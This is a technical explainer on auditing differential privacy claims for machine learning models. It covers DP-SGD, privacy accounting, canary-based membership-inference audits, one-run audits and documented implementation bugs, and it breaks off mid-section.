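# Auditing whether deployed models meet their differential privacy claims

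## What does a differential privacy claim promise, and why does it need checking?

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical limit on how much the output of a computation can depend on any single record in its input. It emerged in 2006 from work on statistical databases. A hospital that adds a little random noise to its average bill can publish the figure while revealing very little about whether a particular patient is in the records. The US Census Bureau, Apple and Google have since used the technique. In machine learning the output is a trained model, and the concern is that outsiders can extract pieces of training data that the model has memorised.

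A developer who trains a model with differential privacy can state a number, epsilon, that bounds how much the model leaks about each record. A smaller epsilon means stronger privacy. For example, *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports an epsilon of at most 2 for Google's one-billion-parameter language model of that name.

Epsilon describes the training procedure rather than the finished model. It compares the distribution of models that training could produce when a given record is in the data with the distribution when the record is left out, and a released model is a single draw from one of the two. Somebody who downloads the weights therefore cannot calculate epsilon from them. The claimed value depends on code that ran inside the company, which must have added enough noise and picked the training examples in the way the calculation requires. NIST, the US standards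 institute, gives the example of a software vendor who guarantees that nobody will be able to re-identify a person in a database, and notes that a lack of standards can hamper effective use of differential privacy.

### The definition as a guessing game

Call two datasets D and D′ neighbours if they differ in one record. A randomised algorithm M, such as a training run that outputs a set of weights, satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

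Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped. When delta is zero, the guarantee is "pure" DP, and epsilon alone caps the ratio between the two probabilities. At an epsilon of 1, the cap is about 2.7. At an epsilon of 10, one record may change the probability of some outcome by a factor of 22,026 (Ponomareva, Hazimeh et al., 2023, *How to DP-fy ML*).

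Delta is a small additive allowance, and it has to be very small. The draft of NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023) describes an algorithm that picks one person out of n at random and publishes that person's data without noise. This algorithm still satisfies the definition once delta exceeds 1/n, so developers aim for a delta well below one over the number of records. Private training normally uses Gaussian noise, for which delta and epsilon trade off smoothly, with a smaller delta corresponding to a larger epsilon, so it does not fail in this all-or-nothing way.

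The definition has an equivalent form as a game. Someone flips a fair coin and trains a model with a certain record if it lands heads, without it if tails. An attacker who knows every other record, and knows the training algorithm, looks at the result and guesses which way the coin fell. This is membership inference under conditions as kind to the attacker as possible. The attacker can make a false positive (guessing "in" when the record was out) or a false negative. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2025), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing*, set out the theorem that connects the two error rates to the definition: an algorithm is (ε, δ)-DP exactly when every guessing rule, on every pair of neighbours, obeys

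FP + e^ε × FN ≥ 1 − δ  and  e^ε × FP + FN ≥ 1 − δ.

Adding the two inequalities shows that the average of the two error rates is at least (1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε). Under pure DP (δ = 0), the attacker is therefore right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). That is 73% at an epsilon of 1, 88% at 2 and more than 99.9% at 8, compared with 50% for a guess made without looking at the model. If an attacker is right more often than the formula allows, epsilon must be larger than the developer stated, which is how a privacy audit arrives at a lower bound on epsilon.

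On these figures an epsilon of 8 looks close to worthless, yet many developers use values around that level. Ponomareva and colleagues call an epsilon of 1 or less strong and anything up to 10 reasonable for many applications, though they concede that a guarantee near 10 "might seem dubious" judged by the definition alone. They argue that real attackers are weaker than the one in the game. An attacker trying to rebuild a whole training example needs far more than one bit of information, and usually starts out knowing far less than the game's attacker does. They cite an experiment in which even an epsilon of 320 cut the success of an extraction attack on a language model fifteenfold. This is decent evidence about extraction, but it does not help someone who worries about an attacker learning whether their record was in the training data, such as a patient in a dataset of cancer cases.

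At any epsilon, DP also permits inferences about a person that don't depend on their own record. In an example from Near and Darais, a model learns that most people named Joe like pumpkin spice lattes. Anyone can then conclude that a particular Joe probably does too, even if he never contributed a record.

### Copies, groups and Gaussian DP

The guarantee covers one record at a time. If the same text appears k times in the training data, or one person contributes k records, the group has weaker protection. An (ε, δ) guarantee for one record becomes (kε, k·e^(kε)·δ) for k records. Under pure DP with an epsilon of 1, three copies have a combined epsilon of 3, which raises the bound in the guessing game from 73% to 95%. Delta grows faster than epsilon. In a worked example from Ponomareva and colleagues, a developer trains with an epsilon of 2 and a delta of 10⁻²⁴ per example, and each user may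 contribute up to 20 examples. Per user, epsilon is then 40 and delta is 4.7 × 10⁻⁶, eighteen orders of magnitude larger than the per-example delta.

A single (ε, δ) pair is also a crude summary of what an attacker can do. Most algorithms satisfy a continuum of such pairs, and the developer chooses which one to report. Near and Darais describe one algorithm whose ε is 1.45 when δ is 10⁻² and 4.39 when δ is 10⁻²⁰.

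Gaussian DP replaces epsilon and delta with a single parameter, mu. An algorithm satisfies mu-Gaussian DP if distinguishing its outputs on two neighbouring datasets is at least as hard as telling, from one draw, whether a bell curve with variance 1 is centred at 0 or at mu. This sets a lower limit on the attacker's false negative rate at every false positive rate. In the coin-flip game, a mu of 1 means the attacker can guess correctly at most 69% of the time. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should report mu. For one private image classifier in the paper, an attacker who accepts 10% false positives can detect at most 61% of true members. A reader who knew only the model's epsilon at a delta of 10⁻⁵ would have to assume that the attacker could detect up to 99.95%.

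### How DP-SGD arrives at an epsilon

Nearly all private deep learning uses DP-SGD, a variant of stochastic gradient descent. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent repeatedly takes a batch of training examples, computes the direction to move the model's weights to reduce its errors on them (the gradient), and moves the weights a little that way. One step of DP-SGD works as follows.

1. Every record enters the batch independently, with the same small probability q. This is Poisson sampling, and it makes the batch size vary from step to step.
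2. The program computes a separate gradient for each example in the batch and shrinks any that is longer than a fixed length C down to C.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients and divides by the expected batch size, B.
4. It adds Gaussian noise to that average and updates the weights with the result.

With η for the step size and σ for the noise multiplier, the update is

w ← w − η × (1/B) × [ Σ clip(gᵢ, C) + N(0, σ²C²) ].

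Clipping limits the length of each example's gradient to C, so adding or removing one record shifts the sum by at most C, and the noise blurs shifts of that size. Without clipping, a single unusual example could have a gradient of any length, and no fixed amount of noise would hide it. Sampling also helps, because each record is left out of most steps and leaves no direct trace in them. Theorists call this privacy amplification, and it accounts for a substantial part of the final guarantee.

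The privacy accountant is the calculation that turns q, σ and the number of steps into a proven upper bound on epsilon for a chosen delta. Adding up the epsilons of the individual steps would give a valid bound, but a very loose one over a long run, so modern accountants compute the whole trade-off between false positives and false negatives numerically. Gomez and colleagues treat these accountants' results as exact up to floating-point precision.

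That exactness depends on how training was carried out. The proof assumes that each batch was chosen at random in the stated way, that the program clipped each example's gradient separately, and that it drew fresh noise of the right size at every step. It also assumes that an attacker sees all the intermediate models, which is cautious because most developers release only the last one. If any of the other assumptions is false, the model may be less private than claimed. The privacy accountant computes epsilon from the training settings, so a bug in the training code can change the model without changing the computed epsilon.

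Sampling is easy to get wrong. Common training software shuffles the dataset and then works through it in fixed-size batches, which is not Poisson sampling. A developer who trains this way but uses an accountant built for Poisson sampling reports an epsilon that nobody has proved for that training run. Ponomareva and colleagues advise that the assumptions behind the accounting should match what happened in training.

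Bugs are also common. Annamalai and colleagues list errors that researchers have found in implementations of DP-SGD and of private synthetic data generators. They also report that manual analysis showed most implementations of the Sparse Vector Technique, a much simpler DP algorithm, were not differentially private at all. Reading the code can miss such errors. Automatic proof by type checking, an older approach, handles only simple algorithms in special programming languages, and it assumes the basic noise routines are correct, although they can contain floating-point flaws.

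### What a complete claim states

Two developers can report the same epsilon but offer quite different guarantees. A precise claim has to include epsilon, delta, the privacy unit, the neighbour relation, the sampling method and the stages of training that the guarantee covers.

The privacy unit is whatever counts as one record, and Near and Darais consider it in many ways more important to real-world privacy than epsilon. In their example, a coffee stand sells 632 lattes in a month, 610 of them to one customer. If the unit is a single sale, DP obscures whether that customer bought one latte more or fewer, but it does not guarantee this for whether the customer bought fewer than 30 or more than 200. If the unit is a person, the guarantee covers both questions. The unit is also a problem for language models, because plain DP-SGD protects one row of a batch, and engineers choose the length of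 a row for reasons other than privacy. The same epsilon therefore gives a different guarantee for sequences of 32 tokens (words or fragments of words) than for sequences of 128, and neither guarantee is for a document or its author.

The neighbour relation is the rule for how two datasets may differ in that one unit. Under add-or-remove, one dataset has an extra record. Under zero-out, a blank replaces the record, and a given epsilon means about the same as it does under add-or-remove. Under replace-one, any other record can replace it, and the guarantee is roughly twice as strong at the same epsilon because replacing a record can change a result more than removing one. In a sum of numbers between −1 and 1, for example, deleting an entry changes the total by at most 1, but replacing a −1 with a 1 changes it by 2.

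It matters which stages of development a privacy claim covers, because a model passes through many hands and programs before release. Ponomareva and colleagues warn that DP-SGD alone may not be enough for a rigorous guarantee if the developer built the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) from private data, or tuned the training settings on private data without accounting for that tuning. The largest gap in coverage occurs when a developer applies DP only to fine-tuning, the short final phase of training. The guarantee then excludes the pretraining data, which is nearly all the data the model learned from. Sinha and colleagues warn that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security.

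Even all six items describe only the mathematical part of a guarantee. NIST's final guidelines, by Near, Darais and Lefkovitz (2025), arrange the factors behind a guarantee as a pyramid. In the 2023 draft, epsilon is at the top, above the privacy unit, and the lower layers include the correctness of the algorithms, security, access control and the way the organisation collects its data. Each layer depends on those beneath it, so epsilon offers no protection against a thief who copies the raw dataset.

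### Internal and external audits

*SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a survey of machine learning governance by Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues (2021), discusses checking claims of this kind. It calls an audit internal when the model's owner is also the auditor, and external when the two are independent. An internal auditor can therefore work from the code, logs and weights, while an external auditor may have only the model's answers to queries if the owner cannot be trusted. The survey uses the terms slightly inconsistently, since it also describes regulators as having full access during internal audits, and a regulator is not normally the owner. The distinction seems to depend more on what the auditor can see than on who employs them.

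The survey has only a few sentences on DP. It notes that DP-SGD comes with an accountant that tracks privacy loss, and that audits after the fact are possible but take a lot of computation. It also reports that recent research had found the accounting not to be tight in practical scenarios, and that it could benefit from external audits. The concern there was an epsilon that overstates the leakage, which is a milder problem than one that understates it. Elsewhere, the survey imagines a regulator who requires an epsilon below 10 and sets fines that increase with the gap between the epsilon a model achieves in practice and the one in the rules. Setting such a fine would require measuring epsilon without relying on the developer's own settings.

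Chandrasekaran and colleagues knew of no way to assure anyone that the batches in the first step of DP-SGD had been picked at random, and they name this as an open problem. The amplification that makes the final epsilon so much smaller depends on that randomness.

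## How can repeated training show that a claim is false?

An auditor can run the guessing game by training the same kind of model many times, with and without a chosen record, and counting how often an attack correctly identifies which models were trained on the record. A success rate above the limit set by the claimed epsilon shows that the claim is false. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) set out this procedure in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, and later audits build on it.

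### Turning an attack into a lower bound

The auditor must be able to run the training code, because the procedure tests a training method rather than one finished model. The procedure has five steps.

1. Take an ordinary dataset and make a second version in which planted records (canaries) replace k of the originals. The canaries are normally k copies of one record.
2. Train several hundred models on each dataset and use them to settle on a test, such as whether a model's error on the canary falls below some threshold. Then discard these models.
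3. Train T new models on each dataset and count how many pass the test.
4. Put a lower confidence limit, p₁, on the pass rate of the models trained with the canaries, and an upper limit, p₀, on the pass rate of those trained without them.
5. Calculate the empirical epsilon as ln(p₁/p₀)/k.

Step 3 needs new models because a threshold that separates one set of models well may do so partly by luck. Dividing by k is necessary because the guarantee for a group of k records is k times weaker than the guarantee for a single record.

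The limits in step 4 come from the Clopper-Pearson method, published in 1934, which estimates a rate from a count without any assumptions about the model or the attack. Suppose the auditor trains 500 models on each dataset, wants 99% confidence, and has a perfect attack, so all 500 models with the canary pass the test and none of the others do. The true pass rate without the canary could still be above zero. If it were 1.054%, there would be a 0.5% chance of seeing no passes, since 0.98946⁵⁰⁰ is about 0.005. The upper limit on that rate is therefore 0.01054 and, by symmetry, the lower limit on the pass rate with the canary is 0.98946. With one canary, the empirical epsilon is ln(0.98946/0.01054), or 4.54.

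An audit of that size cannot show that epsilon is above 4.54. Jagielski and colleagues ran it on models trained without noise, for which the proven epsilon is infinite, and the result was 4.54 even though their attack was right every time. This limit rises only with the logarithm of the number of models, so the same formula requires nearly 16,000 models per dataset to show that epsilon is at least 8. Extra copies of the canary make the attack easier but lower the limit, which drops to 0.57 with eight copies.

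The formula in step 5 is for a delta of zero. For other values, auditors rearrange the inequalities of the guessing game. With a single canary, epsilon is at least

ln[(1 − δ − FN)/FP],

where FN and FP are upper confidence limits on the two error rates. Exchanging FN and FP gives a second valid bound, and the auditor reports the larger.

### Canaries that survive clipping

The choice of canary mattered a great deal. An obvious candidate is a backdoor, such as a picture with a white square in the corner and a false label. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, backdoors gave an empirical epsilon of at most 0.11 once the program clipped gradients, even though it added no noise and the models therefore had no privacy guarantee.

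Backdoors fail because they rely on long gradients. In logistic regression, the gradient for an example is the example multiplied by a number that grows with the model's error on it. Attackers choose records on which the model has a large error, so that a few of them move the model a long way. Clipping removes this advantage by limiting every gradient to the same maximum length. The attacker's records then push the model only modestly, in a direction that ordinary examples also push it, so their effect is hard to detect.

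Jagielski and colleagues instead placed the canary along the direction in which the training data vary least. They scaled it to about the length of a normal example and gave it the label that the model rated least probable. Ordinary examples barely move the model in that direction, so the canary's effect is noticeable even after its gradient is clipped. For a small network trained on shopping records, where the proven epsilon was 4, this canary gave an empirical epsilon of 0.46, compared with 0.04 for ordinary membership inference. Most of their bounds were within roughly a factor of 10 of the proven value.

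A factor of 10 is still a serious limitation when trying to detect false claims. If an audit recovers only a tenth of the true epsilon, a developer can understate epsilon fivefold and pass. Audits can also produce low results for reasons that have little to do with privacy. In the noiseless experiment on Fashion-MNIST, the empirical epsilon was 4.54 when every model started from the same weights, but 0.42 at one clipping setting when the starting weights were randomized as usual.

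### Giving the attacker more power

The gap might mean that the proof overestimated the privacy loss or that the attacks were too weak. To find out which, Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) built six attackers in *Adversary Instantiation*, ranging from one who can only query the finished model to one with every power that the proof for DP-SGD allows.

| What the attacker can do | Empirical epsilon | Proven epsilon |
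|---|---|---|
| Query the final model about a randomly chosen ordinary record | 0.31 (CIFAR-10) | 4 |
| Plant a specially crafted record and query the final model | roughly a tenth of the proven value | various |
| Plant the record and see every intermediate model | 0.25 (Purchase) | 2 |
| Replace the planted record with a new one at each step | 0.37 (Purchase) | 2 |
| Insert a gradient directly | 0.3 | 1 |
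| Insert a gradient and design the rest of the dataset | 3.6 | 4 |

CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs, and Purchase is a set of shopping records. The rows use different data and different values of epsilon, so they are only roughly comparable, but the last attacker is clearly much stronger than the others. Seeing the intermediate models helped attackers surprisingly little.

The results at the top of the table are weak partly because of statistical uncertainty. The weakest attacker on CIFAR-10 correctly identified 1.7% of members, with a false positive rate of 0.2%. Taken at face value, those rates imply an epsilon of about 2.1, but the confidence limits from 1,000 trials reduce the estimate to 0.31. The experiments with this attacker alone took 3,000 GPU-hours.

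The strongest attacker removes everything that could hide the canary. It picks the weights that training changes least and inserts a canary gradient that pushes half of them up and half down. It then fills the rest of the dataset with examples that the starting model already labels perfectly, so their gradients are zero, and sets the learning rate to zero so that noise from earlier steps does not disturb the weights. The guarantee covers all datasets and settings, including these, which nobody would use to train a useful model. The proven bound is almost exactly right against this attacker.

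The result meant that better accounting could not shrink epsilon much further without new assumptions about the attacker. It also meant that auditors who could do enough training runs could use an attack to get close enough to the proven epsilon to expose fairly small errors.

### Needing fewer runs

In *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) assumed the form of the mechanism, which let them obtain strong bounds on ordinary datasets and cut the number of training runs from thousands to two.

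The general formula for epsilon works badly with Gaussian noise. At a typical delta, the (ε, δ) limit only becomes tight for very rare outcomes, and an auditor who assumes nothing about how outcomes are distributed has to run enough trials to observe them. If the outcomes follow a bell curve, the auditor can estimate how likely the rare ones are from the common ones, just as a few hundred height measurements give a fair estimate of how many people are over seven feet tall, even if nobody measured is that tall.

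In their audit, the attacker sees every noisy gradient and can insert a canary gradient. The score for a step is how far the noisy gradient points in the canary's direction. After rescaling, the scores follow a bell curve centred at 1 when the canary is present and at 0 when it is absent, which is exactly the comparison that defines Gaussian DP. The auditor can therefore calculate

μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(1 − FP) − Φ⁻¹(FN),

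where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and FP and FN are again upper confidence limits. A standard formula converts mu into an epsilon at the claimed delta, and the privacy accountant combines the steps into a figure for the whole run.

For a Gaussian mechanism with an epsilon of 1, the general formula turns the error rates of the best possible attack at a false positive rate of 23% into an epsilon of 0.3, no matter how many trials the auditor runs. The Gaussian formula recovers the full value of 1. In one comparison, the general formula needed 100 million observations to get close to the proven epsilon, while the Gaussian formula needed 1,000. Every training step supplies observations, so two training runs are enough. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with a proven epsilon of 8, the new method gave 5.80 and the general formula gave 3.63.

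Nasr and colleagues also planted three bugs in code with a claimed epsilon of 1.27. In the first, the program clipped the average gradient instead of each example's gradient. Older methods detected it but gave bounds below 10, which might suggest that some privacy remained, whereas the new audit gave a bound above 35. In the second, the noise generator could start from only 100 seeds. A similar error had appeared in an official example for JAX, Google's machine learning library. In the third, the noise was slightly too small. The new method detected this error when the true epsilon was 1.57, but the older ones still failed to detect it at 2.17.

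The savings rely on a conversion from mu to epsilon that is valid only if the noise is Gaussian. The debugging tests put the canary in every batch, so they did not check how the program picks batches. The authors warn that their audit would probably miss biased sampling.

An attacker who sees every gradient is also rare outside federated learning, where participants train a model jointly and exchange updates. Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, returned to an attacker who sees only the final model, but let them choose the starting weights. The privacy proof for DP-SGD holds for any starting weights, so it covers this attacker. The attack is also plausible in practice, because developers often start from a public model that someone else trained.

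The auditors first trained the model without privacy on similar data, so that ordinary examples produced small gradients from the start and the canary stood out. At a proven epsilon of 10, this raised the empirical epsilon from 3.41 to 6.48 on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and from 0.69 to 4.96 on CIFAR-10. These are averages over five audits of 200 models each. The method was much less useful for strong guarantees: at a proven epsilon of 1, the empirical epsilon was 0.08 on MNIST and zero on CIFAR-10, partly because 200 models are too few to detect such small differences. Each batch contained the whole dataset, so these audits did not test sampling either.

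### Errors in the code

The best-documented refutation concerns Backpropagation Clipping, a variant of DP-SGD that clips the signals passing through each layer of a network. Its developers reported 98.9% accuracy on MNIST with an epsilon of 0.21, which was about 30 times lower than the state of the art. In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) showed that the developers' implementation had an epsilon above 2.79.

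The canary was a mislabelled digit with a checkerboard pattern in one corner. The auditors chose it from 25 candidate images by training 1,000 models on each and keeping the image that gave the highest bound. They then discarded those models and trained 100,000 new ones with the canary and 100,000 without it. The test gave a positive result for 4,922 of the models trained with the canary and 174 of those trained without it. Even with confidence limits so wide that the chance of error was below one in ten billion, the ratio was far too high for an epsilon of 0.21. Training 1,000 models, which takes about eight hours on one GPU, would have been enough to refute the claim with 99% confidence.

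The fault was in the code, which averaged the error over a batch and so divided each example's gradient by the batch size before clipping. It divided by the batch size again when it set the noise, so the noise was too small by a factor of the batch size, 4,096. The true epsilon was therefore probably far above 2.79, which is only a lower bound. The developers accepted the finding and began correcting the noise, although the correct amount makes the model much less accurate. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier cases of very similar mistakes.

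Their audit showed that something was wrong, but they had to read the code to find out what. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) built a tool that identifies the faulty component, described in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*. It runs a program on one dataset and records the output of every step that adds noise. It then runs the program on a neighbouring dataset with the same random numbers, substituting the recorded outputs at those steps. Code that is supposed to use only noisy outputs should behave identically in both runs. If it doesn't, private data has leaked into it. The tool also checks whether the input to each noisy step changed by more than the program's declared maximum. These checks need no statistics or repeated training, though a slower version of the tool also runs statistical tests on individual components.

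An audit of 12 open-source libraries, including Opacus, SmartNoise SDK and Diffprivlib, found 13 violations. It groups most privacy bugs into four kinds: private data reaching code that should not depend on it, underestimates of how much one record can change a result, noise of the wrong size, and faults in the basic noise routines. According to the audit, the basic routines seldom cause violations, most of which arise where developers connect those routines to other code. All of these are implementation faults, and a developer who relies on a faulty library can inherit them without making a mistake.

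### Shuffled batches with the wrong accounting

Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, compared reported and empirical epsilon when developers train on shuffled batches but report the epsilon for Poisson sampling. They took 101 combinations of settings from two well-known papers on private training, one on image classifiers and one on language models. The image paper states that it used shuffling with Poisson accounting. The language-model paper does not mention shuffling, but its code uses a standard data loader that shuffles. In about two-thirds of the combinations, the empirical epsilon was substantially higher than reported. The largest gap was for a language model with a reported epsilon of 3.00 and an empirical epsilon of 12.73. For an image classifier, the figures were 7.53 and 13.54.

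With shuffling, unlike Poisson sampling, the attacker knows that each record appears exactly once in every pass through the data. In the worst case, all the other records push the model in one direction and the target pushes it in the opposite direction, so the batch that contains the target stands out. The auditors simulated this worst case by adding noise to sums of numbers, ten million times for each setting, and did not attack the published models.

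The simulations refute the reported epsilons, because DP has to hold in the worst case, but they don't show that anyone can extract data from those models. When the auditors trained small networks and let the attacker insert only the target's gradient, the empirical epsilon was below the claimed one in every setting they tried. A somewhat stronger attacker, who could also alter one gradient in each of the other batches, reached an empirical epsilon of 3.46 against a claimed 1.0 with batches of 100 examples, but only 0.96 with batches of 1,000.

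An audit that assumes the form of the mechanism can prove that the code does not do what the developer described, but the stated epsilon may still be true. With 1,000 models, Annamalai and colleagues could show that the attacker's error rates were impossible under Poisson sampling, but they needed 10,000 to show that the rates violated the claimed (ε, δ) limit.

The error here was in the analysis, because the epsilon would be wrong even if the noise and clipping were correct. Theorists have not yet found a tight upper bound for shuffled batches, so the developers could not have just switched to the right accountant. They could have used Poisson sampling instead, though training would have been somewhat slower.

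### Removal mistaken for replacement

A claim can also mislead even when the code and the accounting are both right. Most DP libraries calculate epsilon for adding or removing a record. That epsilon limits what an attacker can learn about whether a person's record was used. But sometimes the attacker already knows that the person took part, and the secret is something in the record, such as a diagnosis used as the label. The attacker then has to distinguish two versions of the same record, so the relevant epsilon is the one for replacing a record, which is larger.

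*Beyond Membership* (Pradhan, Jälkö and colleagues, 2026) presents audits for this case. In one, the attacker finds the weight that training changes least. One version of the target record pushes this weight up as hard as clipping allows, and the other pushes it down. After training, the attacker checks which way the weight moved. The empirical epsilon could exceed the epsilon for adding or removing a record, but it was consistent with the epsilon for replacing one.

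The fault is therefore in how the claim is worded or read. A general theorem converts an (ε, δ) guarantee for adding or removing a record into a (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ) guarantee for replacing one. An epsilon of 8 becomes 16, and delta grows by a factor of almost 3,000. This conversion is needlessly pessimistic for DP-SGD, and Pradhan and colleagues recommend calculating the replacement guarantee directly with a numerical accountant. Opacus does not do this by default, so a developer who wants to protect labels has to run a separate calculation.

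## Can one training run be enough?

Few developers could afford to train a large language model hundreds of times just to audit it. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) tests many canaries in a single run instead of one canary in each of many runs. This gives a valid lower bound on epsilon from one model. The bound is usually well below the proven value, and later work has mostly tried to close that gap.

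### Many canaries in one model

The audit has five steps.

1. Prepare m canaries and flip a fair coin for each. Heads puts the canary into the training data, and tails leaves it out. The rest of the data stays the same.
2. Train the model once.
3. Give every canary a score that should be higher if the model trained on it. An auditor who sees only the final model can use the amount by which the model's error on the canary fell during training. An auditor who sees every step can measure how closely each update lines up with the canary's own gradient, and add up the results.
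4. Guess "in" for the highest scores and "out" for the lowest, and abstain on the rest.
5. Count the correct guesses and find the smallest epsilon that could plausibly produce so many.

Abstaining helps because guesses about canaries with middling scores are little better than chance and would drag down the success rate.

Step 5 relies on a theorem. If training satisfies DP with a delta of zero and the auditor makes r guesses, then for every number v,

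Pr[at least v correct guesses] ≤ Pr[Binomial(r, e^ε/(1 + e^ε)) ≥ v].

The auditor can do no better than r independent guesses, each right with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is the limit from the guessing game with one record.

Suppose an auditor makes 1,000 guesses and gets 800 right. Taken at face value, a success rate of 80% implies an epsilon of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. But some of the correct guesses may have been lucky. If the true success rate were 77.8%, there would still be a 5% chance of getting 800 or more right. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that epsilon is at least ln(0.778/0.222), or about 1.25. That refutes a claimed epsilon of 1 but not one of 1.3. With only one guess per trained model, the auditor would have to train about 1,000 models to make as many guesses.

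The canaries share a model, so the guesses about them are not independent, and the theorem has to account for this. Earlier auditors had attacked many canaries in one run without knowing whether their confidence limits were valid. The proof deals with one canary at a time, assuming that the auditor has the finished model and knows how all the earlier coins landed. Before training, the next coin was equally likely to land either way. Adding or removing that one canary changes the probability of getting this particular model by a factor of at most e^ε. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the coin landed heads, given the model and the earlier coins, is then between 1/(1 + e^ε) and e^ε/(1 + e^ε). The auditor's guess is therefore right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), however the earlier guesses turned out. Repeating the argument for every canary gives the binomial limit.

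This argument also avoids relying on group privacy, because each step of the proof changes a single record instead of comparing a dataset that has all the canaries with one that has none. The auditor therefore does not have to divide the result by the number of canaries, as Jagielski and colleagues had to when they planted several copies of one canary.

### Results with and without access to training

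Steinke and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier, using 5,000 canaries and the CIFAR-10 training set of 50,000 images. The auditor saw every step of training and could insert gradients directly. Each canary gradient was zero except at one randomly chosen weight, and no two canaries used the same weight. For proven epsilons of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the empirical epsilons were 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. At an epsilon of 8, the canaries reduced the model's accuracy from 78% to 76%.

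The real confidence in these figures is a little lower than 95%, because the auditors tried several numbers of guesses and reported the best result. The figures are also clearly weaker than the 5.80 that Nasr and colleagues obtained from two runs at a proven epsilon of 8.

Black-box audits, in which the auditor could insert only pictures, some with false labels, and saw only the final model, did much worse. The confidence limits were too wide with few canaries, and the model could not memorise them all when there were many. Adding 1,000 or 10,000 ordinary examples to the training data lowered the bound sharply, although it had made no difference to the white-box audit. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) report in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* that the method gave only trivial black-box bounds for models trained on real data.

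The contrast probably comes from where the auditor looks for the canary. Each canary gradient has a weight to itself, and the auditor reads the signal there at every step. The auditor can detect a canary image only through the final model's error, which also depends on everything else the model learned. Steinke and colleagues leave open whether their black-box attacks were too weak or whether a model is more private than the proof guarantees when outsiders see only the final model.

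### Why the bound stays loose

The method's estimate can fall well below the true epsilon even when the canaries cannot affect one another. In one simulation, an algorithm publishes 100,000 coin flips separately, each as +1 or −1 plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2. Its true epsilon is 4.38 at a delta of 10⁻⁵. The best audit made 1,510 guesses, 1,439 of them correct, and gave an epsilon of 2.675.

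One cause is again that Gaussian noise reaches the (ε, δ) limit only in very rare outputs. An epsilon of 4.38 permits a success rate of 98.8%, but the auditor was right only 95.3% of the time, despite guessing on just the most extreme 1.5% of the scores. Delta accounts for some of the rest. The theorem has to cover every algorithm with the stated epsilon and delta, including peculiar ones that occasionally leak a lot about many records at once, and this multiplies the effect of delta by 100 or 1,000. Ordinary training is unlikely to behave like this, but Steinke and colleagues found no general way to rule it out.

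For many algorithms, no choice of canaries or attack can close the gap. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2026), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, illustrate this with three toy algorithms that have no privacy guarantee at all:

- **Name and Shame** publishes one randomly chosen record. The auditor learns about a single canary and has to guess blindly about the others.
- **All or Nothing** publishes the whole dataset with a small probability and otherwise publishes nothing. If that probability is 1%, a single run will almost always look perfectly private, and the auditor's expected success rate is 50.5%.
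- **XOR** publishes only whether the number of ones in a list of bits is odd or even. Anyone who knows all the bits but one can work out the last. An auditor who knows none of them can do no better than chance.

With enough runs and the right datasets, repeated training would expose leakage that a one-run audit can miss. Keinan and colleagues prove that a one-run audit can approach the true epsilon only if the algorithm shows its worst leakage often enough, and in a form that the auditor can trace to individual records. Randomised response meets this condition because it processes each person's yes-or-no answer separately. It reports the truth with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is also the highest average accuracy that an auditor's guesses can reach under pure differential privacy. DP-SGD is harder to audit because it adds up the gradients of many records, so the canaries (the auditor's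 test records) can obscure one another. Keinan and colleagues consider this interference the main barrier to one-run auditing. Their proofs assume a delta of zero, but they expect the same problems when delta is small and positive.

Interference also means that adding canaries does not always help. In *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission*, Xiang, Wang and Wang (2025) treat the training run as a noisy channel and each coin flip as a bit that the auditor sends through it. Sending more bits reduces the error due to chance but can make each bit harder to read, so the auditor has to trade variance against bias. Xiang and colleagues also found that the original method was loose for Gaussian noise however carefully they tuned it. To fix this, they stopped describing the algorithm with a single pair of epsilon and delta.

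### Using more of the evidence

A pair of epsilon and delta approximates, with straight lines, the curve that relates an attacker's false positives to false negatives, and it touches the real curve at only one point. *Auditing f-Differential Privacy in One Run* (Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri, 2025) tests the whole curve instead. The auditor assumes a family of curves, such as those of Gaussian DP, which differ only in mu. For each mu, an algorithm calculates an upper limit on the probability of getting as many correct guesses as the auditor did. The auditor rejects the values of mu that make the result too unlikely, then converts the smallest remaining value into an epsilon at the claimed delta.

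The coin flips and guesses are the same as before, so the improvement requires no extra training, but the auditor must choose the right family of curves. Mahloujifar and colleagues note that many researchers expect the final model from DP-SGD to behave like the output of a Gaussian mechanism with extra noise, but nobody has proved it. If this assumption is wrong, the resulting epsilon may not be a valid lower bound.

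A correct guess also says nothing about how clear the evidence for it was. Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, keep the scores themselves. In a white-box audit, a canary's score is a sum over all T training steps. Every step contributes fresh noise, and steps whose batch includes the canary also contribute its clipped gradient, of length C. Sums of many such terms follow a bell curve closely. If q is the probability that a batch includes the canary and σ is here the standard deviation of the noise in one step, the scores (divided by √T) have approximately these distributions:

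- canary left out: mean 0, variance σ²
- canary included: mean √T × qC, variance σ² + q(1 − q)C²

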